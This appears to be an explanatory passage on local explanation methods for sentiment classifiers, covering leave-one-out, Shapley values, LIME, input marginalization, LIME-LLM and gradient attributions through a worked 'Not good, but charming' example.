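# Local Explanations in Sentiment Analysis and Their Extension to Generated Text

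## What it means to explain one sentiment prediction

Sentiment classification labels a text, most often a review of a film or a product, as "positive" or "negative" according to the opinion it expresses. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, trained standard text classifiers on film reviews and found the task harder than sorting documents by topic. Keywords often identify a document's topic, but a reviewer can condemn a film without using one hostile word, as in their example "How could anyone sit through this movie?" A local explanation of a sentiment classifier explains why it gave one particular text its label, usually by marking the words that pushed the prediction one way or the other.

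A sentiment classifier normally computes a probability P that the text is positive, which leaves 1 − P for negative, and outputs the more probable label. For explanations, it helps to convert P into log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). Log-odds of zero correspond to a P of 50%, +2 to about 88%, and −2 to about 12%. Effects measured in probabilities are awkward to compare because adding one unit of log-odds raises P from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%.

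Two collections of film reviews turn up in most of the experiments. SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, had three people rate each of the 215,154 phrases in 11,855 review sentences. IMDB, which Maas, Daly and colleagues introduced in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011), consists of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews that Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes as "highly polar", so lukewarm verdicts are rare in it. (Papers report two very different sizes for SST-2. Socher and colleagues had 6,920 training sentences once they dropped the neutral ones, while Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a suite of language tests, list 67,000 training items. The larger version contains phrases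 as well as complete sentences, a difference that *Towards Efficient NLP* (2021) points out.)

### Local explanations and what they are not

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines a local explanation as an account of why a model M outputs M(x) for a particular input x, and a global explanation as a description of how M works in general. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, although the models being explained have changed.

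Global and local explanations cannot replace each other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature can matter a great deal across a dataset but not for a particular input, or for a particular input but not across the dataset. The word "boring" probably counts toward "negative" in almost any collection of film reviews. In a review that calls a film "never boring", it may well count toward "positive", and a list of the model's most influential words would not show this.

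Most local explanations of text classifiers consist of attribution scores, signed numbers given to the parts of the input. In *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) give each feature xᵢ of an input with features x₁ to x_M a real number φᵢ, its contribution to the model's prediction. With two labels, the simplest convention is that a score above zero means toward "positive" and a score below zero means toward "negative". But in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018), a word scores above zero when removing it lowers the model's confidence in the class being explained. Under that convention, "awful" scores above zero in a review that the model labels negative, so readers have to check which convention each paper uses.

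An attribution score describes how a word affected a classifier's prediction, while a sentiment lexicon lists words with the feeling they carry for speakers of the language. The two can differ, as Pang and colleagues' work on film reviews shows. They asked two graduate students in computer science to list words that mark a good or a bad review, then classified reviews by counting those words. The lists looked sensible ("dazzling", "gripping", "terrible", "boring") but gave only 58% and 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that learned from labelled reviews scored between about 73% and 83%. The researchers also made a third list after looking at word counts in the data, including the test reviews. It reached 69% with only fourteen entries, among them "still" and the question mark. Few people would think of either without seeing the data, but both make sense afterwards,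 since reviewers write "Still, though, it was worth seeing" and "What was the director thinking?" An explanation that marks a question mark as negative could therefore describe the classifier correctly, even if it looks wrong compared with a lexicon.

One can also ask a language model to explain its label in prose. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) counts the result as a local explanation because it concerns a single example, but notes that the field's name for such texts, "rationalization", fits the aim poorly, since a rationalization in the ordinary sense can be false. In an example from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), a chat model correctly labels a hostile review of a film about Ned Kelly as negative. In a separate session, the researchers ask it for the words without which a person could not determine the sentiment, and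 it lists "awful" and "worst". Most readers would pick the same words, so the answer is plausible, meaning that it agrees with the reasons a person would give. The researchers' test nevertheless rated it "not faithful". Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. This is only one example, but it illustrates a general difficulty, which is that the model generates the explanation as a second output that is not computed from the first.

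Attribution scores come from a definite computation on the model. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) separates methods that use information the model produces while predicting from "post-hoc" methods, which perform additional operations after the prediction. In either case, we can ask whether the scores are correct, and for one family of models this is easy to answer.

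### The linear case

A bag-of-words model ignores word order and looks only at which words a text contains, or how often. If the model is also linear, its log-odds are a sum:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, wᵢ is the weight the model learned for that word, and b is a constant that does not depend on any word. A word that is present contributes its weight. Suppose "good" has weight +2, "charming" has +1, "not" has −1, and every other weight and the constant are zero. The review "Good and charming" then gets log-odds of +3, with +2 from "good" and +1 from "charming". Deleting "good" lowers the log-odds by 2, as it would in any other review that contains the word once. Different ways of measuring the contribution of "good" against its absence therefore all give +2.

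Two of the three classifiers that Pang and colleagues tested have this form, although their formulas do not look linear at first. The maximum entropy classifier assigns class c to document d with the probability

$$P(c \mid d) = \frac{1}{Z(d)} \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_{i,c} F_{i,c}(d,c)\Big)$$

where F is 1 if word i occurs in the document and 0 otherwise, λ is a weight for that word and that class, and Z(d) makes the probabilities add up to one. In the ratio of P(positive) to P(negative) the term Z(d) cancels. The logarithm then leaves a sum over the words that occur, and each contributes the difference between its "positive" weight and its "negative" weight. Naive Bayes, which treats words as independent of one another once the class is given, works out the same way: each occurrence of a word adds the logarithm of how much more frequent the word is in positive than in negative reviews.

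Linear models still classify sentiment reasonably well. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) compared several models on IMDB in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*. A linear support vector machine reached 89.6% accuracy and logistic regression 88.9%, against 93.0% for RoBERTa, a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. RoBERTa was limited to 128 tokens per review, roughly a paragraph, so the comparison may well understate its advantage. For the support vector machine, the researchers could calculate each word's attribution score by multiplying its value in the review by its coefficient. But even a linear model can be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that when hundreds or thousands of words contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to take them in, even if the weights are exact.

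The main problem with adding up word weights is that "not" cannot change the weight of the word it negates. Socher and colleagues took 21 positive sentences and their negations and checked whether each model's prediction turned from positive to negative. Naive Bayes with word pairs as features, which has an entry for a pair like "not good", was correct for 19% of them. Their own network, which builds up the meaning of a sentence phrase by phrase, was correct for 71%. Such a network can let "good" have a different effect after "not" than elsewhere, and when it does, it has no single weight for "good".

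### "Not good, but charming"

The four-word review "Not good, but charming" shows the difficulty of explaining one sentiment prediction. Keeping or removing "not", "good" and "charming" gives eight versions of the review, all of which retain "but" and the comma. The table shows the output for each version from a classifier that handles word combinations. The figures are illustrative and easy to add.

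| Words present | Log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| not | −1 | 27% |
| good | +2 | 88% |
| charming | +1 | 73% |
| not, good | −2 | 12% |
| not, charming | 0 | 50% |
| good, charming | +3 | 95% |
| not, good, charming | −1 | 27% |

The classifier gives the complete review a score of −1, or about a 27% probability of being positive, so it labels the review "negative". That label is arguably wrong. Many readers would think the reviewer liked the film a little, because in sentences of the form "X but Y", Y normally matters more. Socher and colleagues' network learned this pattern from the treebank. A local explanation still has to account for the −1, because it describes how this classifier scored the review.

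On their own, the three words have effects of −1, +2 and +1, the same as the weights in the linear example. If these effects added up, the complete review would score +2. The sum matches the classifier's output for "not" with "charming" and for "good" with "charming", but in the two rows that contain both "not" and "good", the output is three units lower than the sum. This shortfall is an interaction, a part of the score that words produce only in combination.

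The effect of "good" on this prediction depends on whether "not" is present. Without "not", adding "good" raises the log-odds by two, both when no other words are live and when "charming" is. With "not", "good" lowers them by one. Deleting it from the review as written moves the log-odds from −1 to 0, and adding it to "not" alone moves them from −1 to −2. All four comparisons are correct readings of the table, but an attribution score gives "good" only one number. One could also score "not good" as a unit instead of scoring "good" by itself.

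Methods such as LIME and Shapley values each have a rule for calculating that number. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input, while Shapley values average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added. The table does not show which rule is right.

The problem persists with current language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows a negative IMDB review whose decisive phrase is "very little positive". Several attribution methods tend to mark only "positive" or a neighbouring word, so a positive word can appear to explain a negative label. The paper's proposed method marks the whole phrase. One sentence chosen to demonstrate a new method is weak evidence that the method is better, but it does show that the old ambiguity occurs in a real review.

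### Why people wanted such explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to help users decide whether to trust and act on a prediction, and developers decide whether to trust and release a model. Developers usually base their decision on accuracy on held-out data, which can be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its accuracy was 94% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. The explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees the header words in the explanation can remove them from the data and retrain the classifier.

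Sentiment classifiers pick up accidental cues too. In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained neural language model, and applied to Amazon reviews. It correctly labelled an unfavourable review negative with high confidence, but LIME marked "back", "the", "anything" and "through" among the most important words. When the researchers deleted some of those words, the classifier labelled the review positive, although "too slow" and "give up" were still in it. When they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review, the label changed from a confident "positive" to "negative". These edits are better evidence than LIME's highlighting because they show that changing the words changes the label. The classifier's confidence would not have revealed the problem,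 and in the team's benchmark of about 8,000 predictions, confidence did not reliably separate sound predictions from unsound ones.

Tung and colleagues then automate the judgement by passing a correct prediction if the words that contributed most are related in meaning to the predicted class. This test flags "back" and "through", but it would probably also flag "still" and the question mark, which were useful cues in Pang and colleagues' reviews for understandable reasons. An odd-looking word in an explanation is a good reason for a developer to check the training data and find out whether the cue is likely to hold in new reviews.

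## Removing words and watching the score

The simplest way to put a number on a word's effect is to delete the word, run the classifier again and subtract. This is leave-one-out. A word's attribution score is the log-odds for the complete text minus the log-odds for the text without that word:

$$\varphi_i = s(x) - s(x_{-i})$$

The classifier gives "Not good, but charming" log-odds of −1. Without "not", it gives +3, so "not" scores −1 − 3 = −4. Without "good", it gives 0, so "good" scores −1, and without "charming", it gives −2, so "charming" scores +1. Scoring every word in a text of M words takes M + 1 runs of the classifier and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

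Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this procedure to three recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They trained the networks on the Stanford treebank with five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They scored each word by the relative change in the negative log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is deleted, rather than by a difference in log-odds. A word scores above zero if it helps the network reach the correct label. Dividing by the starting value makes the scores hard to compare. If deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 99% to 50%, the word scores about 68, but a fall from 60% to 30% gives only 1.4. This probably helps explain why "masterpiece" averaged 104 in one of the networks and "love" only 1.7.

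The negative scores are more interesting because they belong to words that misled the network. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which the treebank labels negative, "revelatory" scored −0.90. The lowest possible score is −1, and −0.90 would mean, for example, that removing the word raised the probability of the correct label from 10% to 79%. Li and colleagues found several recurring patterns among such words. Some describe events in the film rather than its quality. Others have their usual sense reversed by neighbouring words ("the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer"), or appear in a wish ("i should be enjoying this") or a concession, as "revelatory" does. The mistake on "Not good, but charming" also involves a concession.

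Leave-one-out can count the same interaction between words more than once. In the example, the interaction between "not" and "good" is worth −3, and deleting either word removes all of it, so both words' scores include the full −3. The scores therefore add up to −4, although the classifier's output is only one unit below its output for a text with none of the three words.

Redundant words cause the opposite problem. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and the classifier gives +3 whether one or both words are present. Deleting either word alone leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both words zero, although together they account for the whole score.

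### Shapley values

Leave-one-out measures each word's effect as if the word were added last. Shapley values instead average the word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added to an empty text. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them for dividing a group's gains among its members.

Three words can be added in six orders. "Good" raises the score by 2 in the three orders where it comes before "not" and lowers it by 1 in the other three, so its average effect is +0.5. "Not" has an effect of −1 when it comes before "good" and −4 when it comes after, which averages to −2.5. "Charming" always adds 1. The three values sum to −1, which equals the classifier's output. For the redundant pair, the word added first contributes 3 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

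Going through all the orders is unnecessary, because a word's effect depends only on which words are already there:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[s(S \cup \{i\}) - s(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all M words, S is a group of words that does not include word i, and s(S) is the log-odds for the text that keeps only the words in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. Adding "good" to the empty text changes the log-odds by +2, and this case has a share of 2/6. The change is −1 with a share of 1/6 when only "not" is present, +2 with a share of 1/6 when only "charming" is present, and −1 with a share of 2/6 when both are present. Multiplying each change by its share and adding the results again gives +0.5.

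The best-known application of this idea to machine learning is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They consider all explanations made up of a constant plus one score for each feature present, and require three properties. The constant and scores must add up to the model's output for the given input, which is completeness. A feature missing from the input must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, its score must not fall. Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties. Leave-one-out meets the second and third but fails the first, as the sum of −4 shows.

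This argument for Shapley values is strong when the goal is to divide up a score, but weaker when the goal is to predict how an edit would change this review's score. "Good" has a Shapley value of +0.5, but deleting it from the review raises the log-odds by one. A writer who wants the classifier to give the text a more positive rating needs the leave-one-out score, even though it violates completeness.

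When a model cannot take a text with gaps, s(S) needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the words in S, averaged over what might stand in the other places. In practice they simplify this, for example by treating the features as independent. The definition matters even in a linear model, where, with independent features, a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its presence in this text and its average presence. If "good" has a weight of +2 and occurs in 10% of reviews, its SHAP value in a review that contains it is 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8, whereas removing the word would change the score by 2.

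Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute as texts get longer. A text of three words has eight versions, but one of twenty words, a typical length for an SST-2 sentence, has 1,048,576. One remedy is to sample some of the orders at random and average over those. Another is to turn the problem into a regression, which Lundberg and Lee did by borrowing from LIME.

### LIME

The linear model that LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits, its surrogate, sees only which words are present. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the surrogate g that minimises

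$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where z is an altered version of the text x, z′ is its list of ones and zeros for the words kept and deleted, f(z) is the classifier's probability for the label, and D is a distance. The weight π makes errors on versions close to the original count for more.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software handles a text of d distinct words. The software draws a number between 1 and d, deletes that many distinct words at random (every occurrence of each), and repeats this to get 5,000 versions by default. After the classifier has scored them all, the software weights each version by how much of the text is left. With the default setting, a version missing a tenth of its distinct words gets a weight of about 0.98, one missing half gets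 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. The software then fits the linear model, whose weights for the words are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by first selecting K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, and then fitting weights for those K words alone.

"Local" is therefore a generous description, since a version with half its words missing still counts for a good deal. How much this matters is easiest to see with a simpler sampling rule. Suppose each word stays in the text with probability p, independently of the others, every version counts equally, and the surrogate imitates log-odds. The fitted weight of "good" is then its average effect over the sampled versions. "Not" is present in a fraction p of them, where "good" has an effect of −1, and absent from the rest, where the effect is +2:

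$$w_{\text{good}} = 2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

By the same reasoning "not" gets −1 − 3p, and "superb" and "wonderful" each get 3 − 3p.

| Method | "not" | "good" | "charming" | "superb", "wonderful" (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −2.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| Linear fit, p = 1/2 | −2.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| Linear fit, p = 2/3 | −3 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Linear fit, p close to 1 | −4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

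So the same method, applied to the same classifier and the same review, can report that "good" counted for the positive label, against it or not at all. No sampling error is involved. The fits differ because they cover different neighbourhoods, and in a neighbourhood where most words survive, "good" nearly always follows "not". (The agreement between the Shapley values and the fit at p = 1/2 is due to the example, in which words interact only in pairs. With effects that need three words, the two would differ.)

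LIME's sampling is more complicated, so the formula does not apply exactly, but the width of the distance kernel has a similar role to p. A narrow kernel gives most weight to versions that are almost complete. In a real example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" gets a negative weight when the width is about 0.1 and a positive one when it is above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) likewise finds that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

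Nor does the surrogate have to be right about the review it explains. In the simplified fit with p = 1/2 the constant term is 0.75, and the surrogate's log-odds for the complete review are 0.75 − 2.5 + 0.5 + 1 = −0.25, although the classifier gives −1. Lundberg and Lee trace this kind of failure to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by judgement. They derived the weights that make the same regression return Shapley values. A version that keeps k of M words gets

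$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and the complete text, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier on both. For three words, the six versions in between all get a weight of 1/3. The best fit then gives each word its Shapley value from before, halfway between its effect when added first and its effect when added last: −1 and −4 for "not", +2 and −1 for "good", and +1 both times for "charming". In a text of twenty words, this rule gives the same weight to a version with one word left and a version with one word missing, while LIME's default gives them about 0.01 and 0.99. Lundberg and Lee call the regression Kernel SHAP. It needs fewer runs of the classifier than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

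### How well LIME recovers known answers

LIME should work on classifiers that people can read before anyone judges whether it explains a neural network correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, using 1,600 of each for training and the other 400 for testing. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree that use at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words LIME should find. LIME, which also reported ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words each classifier used on each dataset.

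"Why Should I Trust You?" compared LIME with a greedy procedure that keeps removing the word that contributes most to the predicted label until the label changes. The greedy procedure did substantially worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing one word at a time often has no effect on a tree's prediction. Trained classifiers can therefore have the same problem as the "superb" and "wonderful" example, where removing either word alone changes nothing because the other is still there. LIME avoids this problem because it removes many words at once, so some of its altered versions of the text contain neither word.

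The 90% figure is good evidence that LIME finds the relevant words when there are few of them. But it measures only whether those words were on the list, not whether their weights had the right sign and size, so "good" would count as recovered with a weight of +0.5 or −1.

Two further simulations used explanations to make decisions. In one, the researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. Simulated users had to detect such predictions from the explanations alone. LIME beat the greedy procedure, a random choice of words and a gradient-based method called Parzen on both datasets, for four kinds of classifier. Part of its lead over the greedy and random methods may come from the rules. Their lists came without weights, and the user rejected any prediction whose list contained an untrustworthy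 word, whereas with LIME and Parzen the user could work out whether the untrustworthy words were enough to change the prediction. In the other simulation, the user chose between two random forests with equal validation accuracy, one of which relied more on artificial features that would be useless later. Users picked the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with greedy ones.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's weights converge to fixed values as the number of sampled versions of the text grows, and they give a formula for those values. When the kernel is very wide, a word's weight is roughly proportional to the difference between the classifier's average output when that word is kept and the mean of the corresponding averages for the other words. The formula also implies that the explanation for a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, which is helpful for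 random forests because they average many trees.

Their results for simple models are reassuring. One example is a small decision tree that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives those three words large weights and the others almost none, with the largest weights going to words near the top of the tree. They also consider linear classifiers that represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text and rare in others. LIME gives each word a weight of about 1.36 times the model's coefficient times the TF-IDF value. The factor of 1.36 arises because the software rescales the TF-IDF values of each shortened text, so the remaining words count for more. It inflates all the weights about equally and does not change their ranking.

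The convergence proof requires a number of samples that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, the second factor is e^160, a seventy-digit number, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a run with 5,000 samples. The experiments are better evidence, because over 100 runs with default settings the weights for the tree and for a linear model were close to the predicted values. The analysis also leaves out the step that selects K words, and it does not cover the neural networks that people usually want LIME to explain.

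### Whether a text with missing words is a fair test

All three methods run the classifier on texts that nobody wrote. Deleting "good" from the example leaves "Not, but charming", and a typical LIME sample is missing half its words. Because the classifier was trained on ordinary reviews, its output for these fragments may have little to do with how it classifies normal sentences.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that assigns "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. When they replace the second comma with a padding symbol, the probability falls to 89.0%. This fall of 1.75 in log-odds is almost as much as "good" contributes in the table in the previous section, and would make the comma look like strong evidence of praise. They argue that the symbol lowers the classifier's confidence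 because it makes the sentence strange.

Their alternative, input marginalization, asks how the output would change if another word stood in the same place. BERT, which learned in training to guess hidden words, proposes replacements, and the method averages the classifier's probabilities over them:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i})$$

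The first factor is the likelihood BERT assigns to the replacement, and the second is the classifier's probability for the sentence that contains it. Replacing the comma with "not" would cut the probability of "positive" to 45.7%, but BERT assigns "not" a likelihood of only 0.2%, so it hardly affects the average. The attribution score is the difference in log-odds between the original sentence and this average. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries; skipping those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 left 791 on average and barely changed the scores.

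Replacing a word with others that could have stood in its place also changes what the score means. In a review that calls a film "a bit disappointing", input marginalization compares "bit" with words such as "very". "Bit" softens the criticism by comparison, so it gets a score against the negative label. The older method of replacing words with the padding symbol did not capture this effect.

On SST-2, Kim and colleagues found that words people had rated neutral got an average score of 0.053 with their method and 0.175 with the padding symbol. They also tested whether the highest-scoring words mattered by replacing them, again with BERT's suggestions, and measuring how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Their method did best here too. But the scores depend on the model that suggests the replacements. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "movie" in one sentence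 fell from 0.631 to 0.321 and that of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier hadn't changed.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) contest Kim and colleagues' conclusion. They reproduced the result, then compared input marginalization with plain deletion (removing the word and closing the gap), which Kim and colleagues had not done. A smaller area under the falling confidence curve is better. Input marginalization does better when the test replaces words with BERT's suggestions (0.492 against 0.507), and plain deletion does better when the test deletes words (0.424 against 0.473). Each method does better in the test that alters text the way it does, so neither result shows which method is better overall.

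Input marginalization had no advantage over plain deletion in tests without this bias. Pham and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tenth of the words from every SST-2 example and trained new classifiers on what remained. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with words chosen by plain deletion, to 76.2% with words chosen by input marginalization, and to 89.2% with random words. The larger fall suggests that the words plain deletion chose were slightly more useful for classification, but the differences were negligible when larger shares were removed. Plain deletion's choices also overlapped more with the words people had marked in SST sentences, although input marginalization chose fewer unmarked words.

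Their main objection concerns predictable words. In "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a 98% likelihood, so the average over replacements consists almost entirely of the original sentence. The classifier's probability therefore cannot move by more than about two percentage points, however the classifier uses the word. The score stayed near zero even after the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer. BERT guesses the missing word correctly about half the time on SST, so this affects many words. An attribution score should describe this classifier, which could rely on "stepping" heavily even if the word tells a reader nothing that the context doesn't already imply. "Good" in the running example might have the same problem, since a language model would probably fill "Not ___, but charming" with other words of praise.

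Pham and colleagues argue that more natural text does not help because a single gap does little harm. Deleting one word lowered the accuracy of their SST classifier by 3.5 points and replacing it lowered accuracy by 2.2, while LIME's samples lowered it by 16.4. This explanation is reasonable, but accuracy is a coarse measure of harm. In the comma example, the score fell from 97.9% to 89.0% without changing the label, so the drop would not affect these accuracy figures. The 16.4-point drop also does not isolate the effect of unnatural text, because a review that has lost half its words has also lost much of its content.

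If broken text is mainly a problem for LIME, fluent replacements should help LIME most, and to some extent they did. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's most likely words, the explanations did slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, though they agreed slightly less well with the words people had marked.

### LIME-LLM

Large language models can fill many gaps at once with fluent text, but that text is not necessarily informative about the classifier. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five methods for changing a BERT classifier's output with as small an edit as possible. Methods based on large language models produced the most natural sentences but often failed to change the output.

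Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, try to keep the fluency and control the edits. Their method chooses which words to hide. For each pattern of hidden words, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes one new text by filling the gaps, with instructions to leave the other words unchanged. Half of the texts should preserve the classifier's label, and half should reverse it. For the second half, the method preferentially hides words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and forbids synonyms, because the language model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor", which is fluent but doesn't change the label. After the classifier scores all the texts, the method fits a linear surrogate as in LIME, with weights that combine each text's word overlap with the original and its similarity in meaning. The procedure uses 20 texts per explanation,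 compared with LIME's default of 5,000.

The researchers tested it on BERT classifiers with 50 texts each from three collections: SST-2, HateXplain, which contains offensive posts, and CoLA, which contains sentences that are or are not grammatical. They compared the scores with words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5. PR-AUC, the second measure, penalises unmarked words near the top of the list more heavily. The SST-2 results were:

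| Method | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.366 |
| Partition SHAP (Shapley values for groups of words) | 0.529 | 0.455 |
| Integrated Gradients (uses the model's internals) | 0.665 | 0.483 |
| LLiMe (a language model paraphrases freely) | 0.439 | 0.299 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.425 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME's ROC-AUC by 34% to 135% across the three collections. The gain is smallest on SST-2, where LIME-LLM is also behind both Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradients by the second measure. They say this is because fluent edits change whole phrases and so spread the credit over several words. The comparison with free paraphrasing is the most convincing result. It supports the idea that one should know exactly which words changed between two texts, since the surrogate cannot separate the effects of vocabulary, grammar and tone when a paraphrase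 changes them all at once.

The lead over Integrated Gradients is too small to rely on with 50 sentences. It also depends on the language model, because ROC-AUC on SST-2 was 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.578 with GPT-4.1. The paper calls its combined weighting consistently better than either of its parts, but its own figures show that similarity in meaning alone did better on SST-2 (0.697) and word overlap alone did better on CoLA (0.622 against 0.598). LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA is also odd, because it means that LIME ranked the marked words below the unmarked ones most of the time. Noise from broken sentences should pull a method's score towards 0.5, so the cause must be more systematic, perhaps the way the comparison treats positive and negative scores.

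More importantly, the experiment measures plausibility. The annotators marked the words that justify the label to a person, and nobody checked which words the BERT classifier had used. The classifier had labelled all the test texts correctly, which makes it more likely that it used words similar to the ones they marked. The design could also favour plausible answers. A language model that has learned which words carry sentiment writes the replacements, and the method hides strong sentiment words when the label is meant to change. With 20 texts for a sentence of about 20 words, the data barely determine the surrogate, so these choices are likely to influence the weights. For the Amazon review classifier that responded to "back" and "through", an explanation that credited "too slow" would have agreed better with human annotators but been wrong about the classifier.

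The method is fast enough for an occasional explanation but slow for routine use. Explaining the 150 test texts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 58 minutes, about 23 seconds each. Ribeiro and colleagues reported under three seconds on a laptop for LIME with 5,000 samples and a random forest of 1,000 trees. Free paraphrasing with LLiMe took eleven hours. Mihaila and colleagues have not tried their method on longer texts, which have more words to hide and more ways to fill the gaps.

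## Reading word importance from inside the model

Removal methods need only the classifier's outputs, but most must run the classifier many times. Someone with access to the network itself can instead compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the input changes. Training a neural network also uses gradients, so standard software can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass, however many words the text has.

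A rate of change requires inputs that can vary gradually. One formula reproduces all eight log-odds for "Not good, but charming" and also accepts values in between:

$$f = -n + 2g + c - 3ng$$

Here n, g and c are 1 when "not", "good" and "charming" are present and 0 when they are absent, and −3ng is the interaction. In the complete review, the slope of f is 2 − 3n = −1 with respect to g, −1 − 3g = −4 with respect to n, and +1 with respect to c. These slopes equal the leave-one-out scores because f changes along a straight line when only one variable moves, so the slope at the complete text gives the full effect of removing the word. In a neural network, f usually follows a curve, and the gradient then describes only the effect of tiny changes.

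Neural classifiers represent each word by a vector, a list of perhaps 60 or several hundred numbers, and the gradient has an entry for each number. Squaring a word's gradient entries and adding them up measures how strongly the word affects the output, but not whether it raises or lowers it. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the matching number in the word's vector before adding, which keeps the sign and estimates how much the output would fall if the vector shrank to zero. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for explaining language models that uses this multiplication by default in its gradient methods.

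Both versions fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0. A sentiment classifier's output can level off in the same way when a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and both words then score zero, as they did with leave-one-out.

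### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline in the example is a text without the three words, then n, g and c all equal α along the path. The slope for "good" is 2 − 3α, which falls from +2 to −1 and averages +0.5, the word's score. "Not" scores −2.5 and "charming" +1. All three scores equal the Shapley values.

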